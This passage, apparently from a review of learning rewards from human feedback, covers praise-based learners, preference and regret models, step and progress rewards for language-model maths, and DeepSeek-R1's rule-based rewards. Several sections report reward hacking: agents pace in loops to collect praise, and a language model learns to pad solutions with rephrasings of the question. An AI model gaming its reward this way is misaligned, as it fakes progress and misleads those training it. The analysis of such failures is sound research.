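Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house by the path, and punished walking backwards or into the garden. This teacher succeeded with all six programs, including the four maximising ones. People didn't discover this strategy, and they praised intermediate steps just as much when the learner was exploiting the praise. In experiment 3a, they even gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

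These results are strong evidence that people don't design feedback as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Someone who judges each step separately and never works out why the dog is pacing would produce the same loops as someone deliberately sending messages. The task also had no reward apart from the feedback and no penalty for taking a step. With a small penalty per step, some of the loops would no longer yield a net positive reward.

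Evidence from people who receive punishment supports the view that punishment is a form of communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one, although a harmless punishment should have no effect if punishment is only an incentive.

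### Four ways to learn from one moment of praise

Each interpretation of feedback leads to a different algorithm. Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right from cell 2 and the person sends f = +1. In the simplest interpretation, f is an ordinary reward, and Q-learning adds to it the value of the rewards the agent expects to collect afterwards.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats f as a judgement of the action. The person has already considered where the action leads, so the program doesn't need to add an estimate of future reward. It learns to predict the person's feedback, H(s, a), and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It has to spread each signal over the last few actions because people take a moment to react.

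COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), treats f as the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the agent does on average in that state. MacGlashan and colleagues designed it after finding that people's feedback for the same behaviour depended on how the agent had behaved before. COACH changes the policy π directly, making a praised action more likely.

Loftin and colleagues treat both the feedback f and silence as evidence about which action the person considers correct. Their program models how often the person makes mistakes, withholds praise for a correct action and withholds punishment for a wrong one.

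In the table, estimates start at 0, both actions start equally likely, and the learning rate α is 0.5. In the last row, the person judges actions correctly 90% of the time.

| Reading of f | Update rule | After one praise for "right in cell 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (Q-learning) | Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)] | Estimated return rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Judgement (TAMER) | H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[f − H(s, a)] | Predicted feedback rises from 0 to 0.5 |
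| Improvement (COACH) | θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a \| s), where θ are the policy's settings | Probability of going right rises from 50% to 62% |
| Evidence (Loftin and colleagues) | P(a is correct \| f) ∝ P(f \| a is correct) · P(a is correct) | Probability that right is correct rises from 50% to 90% |

Q-learning and TAMER have the same estimate after the first praise, but their estimates diverge as training continues. If the person praises every step to the right and ignores every step to the left, TAMER's predictions settle at 1 for right and 0 for left in each cell, so the agent walks to the goal. Q-learning also counts later praise, and in cell 3 its estimate for turning back and pacing reaches 4.7, compared with 1 for finishing.

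TAMER and COACH behave differently once the agent has nearly mastered a step. Suppose it already goes right 95% of the time. Praising it again changes COACH's policy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the person gets bored and stops praising, COACH changes nothing, because the feedback f is 0. A version of TAMER that records silence as a score of 0 would lower its predicted score for the step, even though the step is good.

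Ho and colleagues' second pair of experiments only partly supports COACH's assumption that feedback measures improvement. Under that assumption, praise should disappear once the dog always takes the right step, but it fell only to about 0.65 after two perfect days and 0.43 after seven.

The meaning of silence depends on the person giving feedback. If someone withholds praise for 10% of the steps they think are correct and punishment for 90% of those they think are wrong, their silence lowers the probability that a step was correct from 50% to 18%. For someone with the opposite habits, silence raises it to 82%. Loftin and colleagues' program can estimate these habits as it learns. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues similarly argue in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning* that doing nothing has to count as an intentional action in interaction generally.

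### How far ahead an agent should look

The discount factor sets how short-sighted an agent is, and TAMER is at the short-sighted extreme. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), Knox and Stone trained agents on human feedback with different discount factors. Short-sighted agents did better in tasks that end at a goal. Agents with high discount factors tended to repeat loops of behaviour that earned praise, because people gave mostly positive feedback.

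In the corridor, for example, if a person praises steps right and never criticises, an agent in cell 3 can finish now for a reward of 1 or pace back and forth for a discounted total of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. Finishing is better only if γ is below about 0.62. An agent with a higher γ, which gives more weight to future rewards, will keep pacing and will not reach the goal.

A short-sighted agent needs feedback in almost every situation it meets, whereas a far-sighted one can learn that the goal is good and work out how to get there from somewhere new.

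Knox and Stone found that foresight works much better if the task doesn't stop at the goal. Suppose that on reaching cell 4, the agent reappears in cell 0 and the praise continues. With γ = 0.9, walking right forever now has a return of 10, while pacing returns at most 5.3. Reaching the goal no longer ends the praise, so pacing is no longer the better choice. But the surplus of praise caused trouble again when the program concentrated its updates on states near the agent, as it would have to in a large task.

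### What people compare when they compare two clips

Preference comparisons avoid the problem of how much a press of the button is worth, but the program still has to assume what makes a person prefer one clip to another. Most methods assume that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the higher sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead choose the clip that is closer to the best possible behaviour. They measure the shortfall by its regret, which, in a task without randomness or discounting, is

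regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the value of a state under the best policy. Regret is 0 if every action in the clip was the best available and positive otherwise. Both models use the choice formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan applied to every kind of input, here with β = 1. A clip's score in the formula is its summed reward under one model and minus its regret under the other.

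One example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip starts, but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −10.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
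| Escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The clip that heads for the wall has the higher summed reward, so the summed-reward model predicts that 73% of people will choose it. The regret model predicts that almost everyone will choose the clip that escapes. Most readers will probably find the second prediction more plausible.

### The delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants learned the rules by playing, with the rewards described as dollars. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers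 from 50 people.

Each model's score was its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on answers it had not seen. Random guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model predicted people's answers better.

Neither model predicted people's answers well, though. A loss of 0.57 means giving the answers people chose a probability of about 57% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 54% for summed reward. Part of the error is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same" and neither model can do better than a coin toss on those answers.

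A more direct test used pairs of clips that all had the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. If they had only added up rewards, the improvement should not have affected their choices.

The choice of model also affected learning. With only about 18 to 90 answers, the program found a nearly optimal policy more often with the regret model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model usually still did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers purely to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

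The regret model is hard to use in practice because a program has to solve the task again for each reward function it considers, to find the values of states. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on a set of policies computed in advance. The model also assumes that people can recognise good play. The game tested this assumption fairly hard, since the best move was designed to be difficult to see from most positions, but the participants had been taught the exact rewards.

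The full regret model also assumes that people ignore luck when they judge a decision, so buying a winning lottery ticket counts as just as bad as buying a losing one. The delivery game had no randomness, so its data can't show whether people judge this way.

### Progress information in a comparison

Regret contains the same information as the ideal potential function. Suppose each step in the corridor costs 1 and there is no discounting, so cells 0 to 3 have values of −4, −3, −2 and −1. One clip shows the agent walking from cell 0 to cell 2, and the other shows it walking from cell 3 back to cell 1. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will split evenly between the two. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the walk towards the goal.

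Rearranging the formula shows where the extra information comes from:

−regret = sum of rewards + V(end) − V(start).

The last two terms are the shaping reward for the whole clip when the potential is the true value function. A person who chooses by regret therefore compares how much progress each clip makes. They need some sense of which states are promising, but unlike someone writing a potential function, they don't have to put it into numbers.

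Whether people compare clips by total reward or by progress matters most when reward is sparse. Any two clips that end before the goal then have the same total, so someone who only added up rewards would have no basis for choosing between them. Someone who judges progress can still choose between nearly every pair.

If people judge progress but the program treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward, the reward function it fits will include the change in value as well as the original reward. In a task without randomness, the shaping theorem implies that this addition alone is harmless. A constant added to every step is more dangerous, because it does not affect comparisons of summed reward between clips of equal length. If the program adds 2 to each step's reward, both clips in the corridor gain 4 and the predicted preference stays the same. But each step's reward is now 1 instead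 of -1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Under the regret model, the predicted preference would change, because the constant alters which actions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model, a program can always recover a reward function with the right set of best policies. They also show that the summed-reward model offers no such guarantee.

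### Changing the question people answer

Knox and colleagues suspected that people comparing clips can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If so, a researcher can bring people's answers closer to the program's assumption instead of looking for an assumption that fits their answers.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model by changing how they express what they want, without changing what they want. In three studies, they showed participants the quantity that the model relies on, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. All three approaches significantly affected how closely the answers matched the model.

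Researchers can show people the regret or summed reward of each clip only if they already know the reward function, in which case they have little need to ask. Rewording the question avoids this limitation, as does training people on a practice task with known rewards before they judge a new one, but both add to the work of collecting answers. A researcher choosing between forms of input therefore needs to account for more than the few seconds it takes to pick a clip, because people may first need to learn what the choice is supposed to mean.

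## Large-scale practice: step labels, progress judgements and written instructions

When people compare two clips, their answers may reflect either total reward or progress. Asking only about progress reduces this ambiguity. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) showed people two pictures of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and asked which was closer to completing the task. The arm had to open a sliding cabinet, then a microwave, then a hinged cabinet.

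The 2,678 answers came from 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, all acquaintances of the research team. Each saw a video of a successful attempt and then up to 30 pairs of pictures, with buttons for left, right and "I don't know". The average volunteer needed about two minutes, so each answer took four or five seconds and all the volunteers together spent less than four hours.

### Why wrong answers only cost time

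A program uses these answers to estimate each state's distance from the goal, with the same kind of choice formula as other preference methods. The agent keeps a list of the states it has visited. In each episode it picks one, usually one with a low estimated distance, goes there and then acts at random for a while. It adds any new states it finds to the list.

The answers have no other role. The agent learns how to act through hindsight relabelling, as in D-Shape, so it learns the route from cell 1 of the corridor to cell 3 by walking it, regardless of what anyone said about the two cells.

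Suppose the agent has visited cells 0 to 3 and their estimated distances are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the chance of picking a cell is proportional to exp(−distance), the agent explores from cell 3 in 64% of episodes and from cell 0 in 3%. If people got every answer backwards, these two figures would swap, and the agent would need about 20 times as many episodes to explore from cell 3 equally often. It would still reach cell 4 eventually and learn the route from that attempt. If the backward answers were its reward, it would instead learn to stay in cell 0.

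This protection works only if the researchers have specified the goal separately. It also covers only whether the agent is at the goal when the episode ends, so it does not penalize detours.

Torne and colleagues compared the two uses of people's answers on six simulated tasks, with a program answering in place of people. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over four training runs. Each task has its own scale, and lower is better.

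| Task | Answers guide exploration | Answers become reward | Hand-written distance as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The results in the first column are clearly better than those in the second, but the agents also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers. The last column suggests that the algorithm or the design of the reward matters a lot. The hand-written distance function generated the simulated answers, and when used as a reward it failed on stacking and building just as badly as the answers did.

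In the kitchen, the crowd's real answers led to faster learning than simulated ones. They also worked better than 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that variety among the people does no harm. That is plausible, but the crowd also gave 60% more answers, which could explain the difference.

They also used simulated answers to test the effect of errors. In the four-room task, where the start is about 1.6 units from the goal, they added noise of 1 unit to the distances behind the answers. The estimate then had three promising regions, only one of them at the goal. The agent explored all three and still succeeded, though more slowly. Five answers per round of questions worked about as well as 20 or 100, so many of a large crowd's answers may be redundant.

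The method also worked on a real robot that learned to pick up and place objects. One person gave about 130 answers, perhaps ten minutes' work, over 20 or 30 hours of practice (the paper gives both figures). The robot started from five demonstrations. The program imitated them and also turned them into comparisons by assuming that later states are closer to the goal. A walk along the corridor visits five cells, so it yields ten such comparisons without anyone answering a question.

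### Marking the steps of a solution

A language model solving a mathematical problem gets a sparse reward, much like the corridor's. The state is the problem plus the lines written so far, the action is the next line, and the only obvious reward is 1 for a correct final answer. One wrong line in a twenty-line solution can make the answer wrong, and the reward of 0 doesn't show which line it was.

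People can supply that information with step labels. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual procedure. An annotator reads the problem, a standard solution and the model's solution, and looks for the first significant error. A step is a significant error if its reasoning is wrong or if it makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. The annotator marks every step before the error as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. These labels are used to train a process reward model, which predicts step labels for new solutions. An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives one score to the whole solution.

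In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released the best-known set of step labels, about 800,000 in total. A scorer trained on step labels picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on final answers. Both scorers only chose among finished attempts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model trains on step scores as reward.

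Looking for the first error saves work because the annotator can stop reading there. It also has an odd consequence when a model notices its own mistake. The table shows a solution to 17 × 24 and the model's chances of reaching the right answer, all invented. The chance is 0.5 before the first step.

| Step | First-error label | Chance of success after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need 17 × 24." | Correct | 0.5 | 0 |
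| "17 × 20 = 340." | Correct | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| "17 × 4 = 58." | Incorrect | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| "No, 17 × 4 is 68." | Incorrect | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| "340 + 68 = 408." | Incorrect | 1 | +0.2 |

The rule marks the correction as incorrect, even though it is the most useful step in the solution. This mattered little when models rarely went back over their work, but newer models do so constantly.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

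Step labels from people are expensive, so later researchers had programs estimate them. A program takes an unfinished solution, has a model complete it many times and counts how often the answer is right. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that scorers trained on these estimates measured the wrong thing. They report that these scorers had improved on outcome scorers by only 1 to 2%, with especially limited gains when they supplied the rewards for training.

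Those scorers reward a step with the chance of success after it, shown in the third column of the table. A model can then collect reward by padding its solution. Each extra "We need 17 × 24" at the start adds another 0.5, just as each return to cell 2 of the corridor earned the agent more reward. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with a strong solver's chance of success after each step, it learned to produce only rephrasings of the question.

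They propose rewarding the change in the chance of success, the last column, which gives padding nothing. If Φ(s) is the chance of success from an unfinished solution s, the reward for a step is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the shaping reward of a potential function with γ = 1, and Setlur and colleagues cite potential functions as their starting point. When the rewards are summed over a whole solution, the middle terms cancel, leaving the final chance minus the initial one (1 − 0.5 in the table). The final chance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an agent that maximised the sum would maximise the outcome reward minus a constant.

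However, their training rule departs from the theorem. It credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps, much as TAMER treats praise. The rule adds this credit to the model's chance of success after the step. Suppose the model succeeds 50% of the time after step A and 40% after step B, while the solver used to measure progress gains nothing from A and 0.3 from B. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7, so training favours B even though the model currently succeeds less often after it. This may help later if B leads to an approach the model can learn to finish, but the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee it.

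The choice of solver, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, matters a lot. If the prover is the model itself, the extra reward changes nothing, because the training rule already accounts for the model's own chances of success. A very weak or very strong prover doesn't show progress either, because it fails or succeeds whatever step the model takes. Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the model improves in one update. The bound rises when the prover's scores differ strongly between the steps the model might take, and falls when those scores conflict with the model's own chances of success.

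A simple way to get a suitable prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the model succeeds with probability q on one attempt, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For example, a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the prover's success probability from 1 − 0.9ᴷ to 1 − 0.7ᴷ.

| Attempts (K) | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
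|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts double the signal, while 32 reduce it to almost nothing. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the scores to search for solutions, and four attempts (K = 4) generally worked best. Their largest model did better with a smaller, weaker model as its prover than with itself as the prover.

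In training, progress rewards raised accuracy on mathematical problems by about 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. The experiments used two fairly small models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. People supplied only a set of problems with known answers, and a program computed the whole potential function from it without any human step labels.

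### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a much larger model without step rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for mathematics, programming and logic comes from fixed rules. A program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code on test cases. It also adds a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

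The company did not use learned reward models for these tasks, either to score steps or to score outcomes. It had observed that in large-scale training, models find ways to score well without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

The model tries each problem 16 times, and the method scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If four attempts are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every line of an attempt gets the same score, so in the example above "17 × 4 = 58" would get as much credit as the line that corrects it. When all 16 attempts are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to training, even if some attempts were closer than others.

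Sparse reward was enough here partly because the model could already reach the goal by chance. Before this training, the R1-Zero version solved 15.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one right answer about 93% of the time if all problems were equally hard, though in practice they vary. By the end of training, it solved 77.9%. During training it also began to re-examine its work much more, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

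This shows that a model can learn to reason very well without step rewards, but not that step rewards would have made it worse. To explain its choice, the company cites what it had observed rather than a side-by-side trial.

DeepSeek did use learned rewards where no program can check the answer. To judge helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model choosing the better of each pair. It used such rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking. The company also added a bonus for reasoning in a single language, which slightly lowered performance but produced results that readers prefer. This bonus was meant to change which behaviour is optimal, so it would have defeated the purpose to use potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the optimal behaviour stays the same.

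### Step scoring in 2026

Researchers still study step scores, but they now use few human labels and are warier of making a learned scorer the main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on such a scorer problematic because a model in training can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the scorer with checks that a program derives from the declared inputs and outputs of each operation. These checks need no labels and involve no learned judgement that a model could exploit, but they work only where someone can state formally what a valid step looks like.

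*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that step scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and do worse than a general language model asked to criticise each step.

Other researchers are applying step scoring outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to systems that look up documents while they reason, where a step can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved text. Its scorer writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) checks each step of a biological laboratory protocol and also predicts the type of error. In areas like these, a final answer is harder to check automatically, so there is more reason to judge the steps. These are research systems, though, so they are only weak evidence of how the largest AI companies train their models.

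### Written rules and reward code

People can write down what makes a step good and let a model apply the rules, instead of labelling steps one by one. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a step scorer for several subjects on synthetic data, a good step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before and a reasonable direction to try. A correct step that adds little, such as a restatement, is labelled only "OK".

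Under these rules, the correction in the 17 × 24 example would count as a good step, because the rules explicitly allow a good step to repair an earlier mistake. A sensible idea that leads nowhere would also count as good, although a progress reward would give it zero or a negative score. A step that takes extensive effort to check counts as bad, even if it is correct, so training on these scores would encourage a model to avoid difficult but valid arguments. Whoever writes the rules makes these choices for every step the model produces, whereas one annotator's odd judgement affects one label.

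DeepSeek divided the work in the same way, on a larger scale, to build its safety reward. It wrote guidelines, collected 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe according to them, and trained a reward model on the labels. The guidelines are short enough for a person to read and dispute, but people can't read the reward model used in their place during training.

A language model can also write the reward function as code. Eureka (2023), an early and influential system, had GPT-4 write several reward functions for a simulated robot, trained an agent on each, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could write better ones. A person could add comments in plain language. This method automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues saw among researchers, but it keeps some of the risk of fitting the reward to one learning algorithm. It also needs a separate measure of success to choose between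 the reward functions, so a person still has to specify the task correctly once.

### Subgoals from a language model

A safer use of a model's suggestions is to put them into a potential function. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, give a language model a written task and a description of the surroundings. It returns an ordered list of subgoals, plus a rule that assigns every state to a stage k, from 1 up to the number of subgoals. The potential is

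Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) · (1/k),

where t is the current step and T the time limit. It falls as time passes and rises when the agent enters a later stage. With a limit of 100 steps and their discount factor of 0.991, an agent that moves from stage 1 to stage 2 on its fiftieth step gets 0.24, while one that stays in stage 1 loses about 0.005.

This potential, unlike Okudo and Yamada's count of subgoals, can decrease when an agent falls back to an earlier stage, which suits tasks in which a robot can drop what it has picked up. But it requires every state to be assigned to a stage. Okudo and Yamada thought this kind of work was too much to ask of a person, and here the language model does it.

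Gu and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the best policy, but the potential isn't 0 when an episode ends, and their published algorithm doesn't reset it. With four stages, an agent that runs out of time in stage 1 loses 0.40 in discounted reward, while one that runs out in stage 4 loses 0.10. If a last attempt at the goal risked sending the agent back to the start, this difference could make waiting in stage 4 more rewarding than trying. Because reaching the goal earns a large reward, this would happen only if the attempt had a low chance of success, and their test tasks don't seem to present this choice.

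The agents learned each task from 1,000 recorded trajectories, without trying it themselves. In two simple grids, every method found the shortest route, and shaping only made learning faster. The table gives success rates over 100 trials in two harder mazes, where the agent pushes a ball with small forces.

| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded trajectories | 49% | 51% |
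| Same learning algorithm, no shaping | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation, with the same subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| A method that learns its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| *STO-RL* | 68% | 55% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, and shaping roughly tripled the success rate in both mazes. The abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms the others is too strong, because imitation did slightly better in the medium maze. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results in that maze can't distinguish the method from imitation or even from the recorded trajectories.

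Gu and colleagues also tried subgoals from four language models in the medium maze. Some models placed subgoals in dead ends, but the order was mostly right and the agents still did reasonably well. The study didn't test random subgoals, which did nearly as well as human-chosen ones in Okudo and Yamada's four-rooms task, and it didn't have people choose subgoals for the same mazes. The results are therefore better evidence for shaping with subgoals in general than for the language model's choice of them.

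### What people still have to supply

In each of these approaches, a program does part of the work, usually assigning a number to every state. The person does less, but their mistakes become harder to notice.

| Approach | What people supply | What a program adds | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing states | The goal and quick judgements of which state is nearer | An estimated distance for every state | That the goal is the right one |
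| Step labels | The first error in each solution | A score for steps nobody has read | That the scores hold for new kinds of problem |
| Progress rewards | Problems with known answers | A chance of success after each step | That right answers come from sound reasoning |
| Fixed rules | Known answers, test cases and a format | An automatic check | That the tests cover what matters |
| Written criteria | A page of rules | Labels and a scorer | That the rules say what their writer meant |
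| Subgoals from a language model | An instruction, a description of the surroundings and a test for success | Subgoals and a stage for every state | That the stages are in the right order |

We mostly have to infer whether this makes the person's work easier. The two minutes that Torne and colleagues report is a rare measurement of people's time, but the study had no workload questionnaire and no second group who gave demonstrations or named subgoals instead. Someone also had to build the website, make the video and define the goal. A count of step labels doesn't show how tiring it is to look for errors in other people's algebra, or how often two annotators would agree. When a company trains one large model with one kind of reward, there is usually no otherwise identical model with a different reward to compare it with.

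The checking can also take substantial work. For their mazes, Gu and colleagues had to divide the continuous space into cells and write the map into the prompt as a grid of numbers. After that, anyone could draw the subgoals on the map and spot one in a dead end. A robot arm described by 25 numbers has no such map, so a person would have to read the stage rule as code or watch examples from each stage. Ranking a few episodes, as Muslimani and colleagues suggest for testing a reward function, wouldn't reveal a bad potential, because their coefficient is designed to be unaffected by potential-based shaping.
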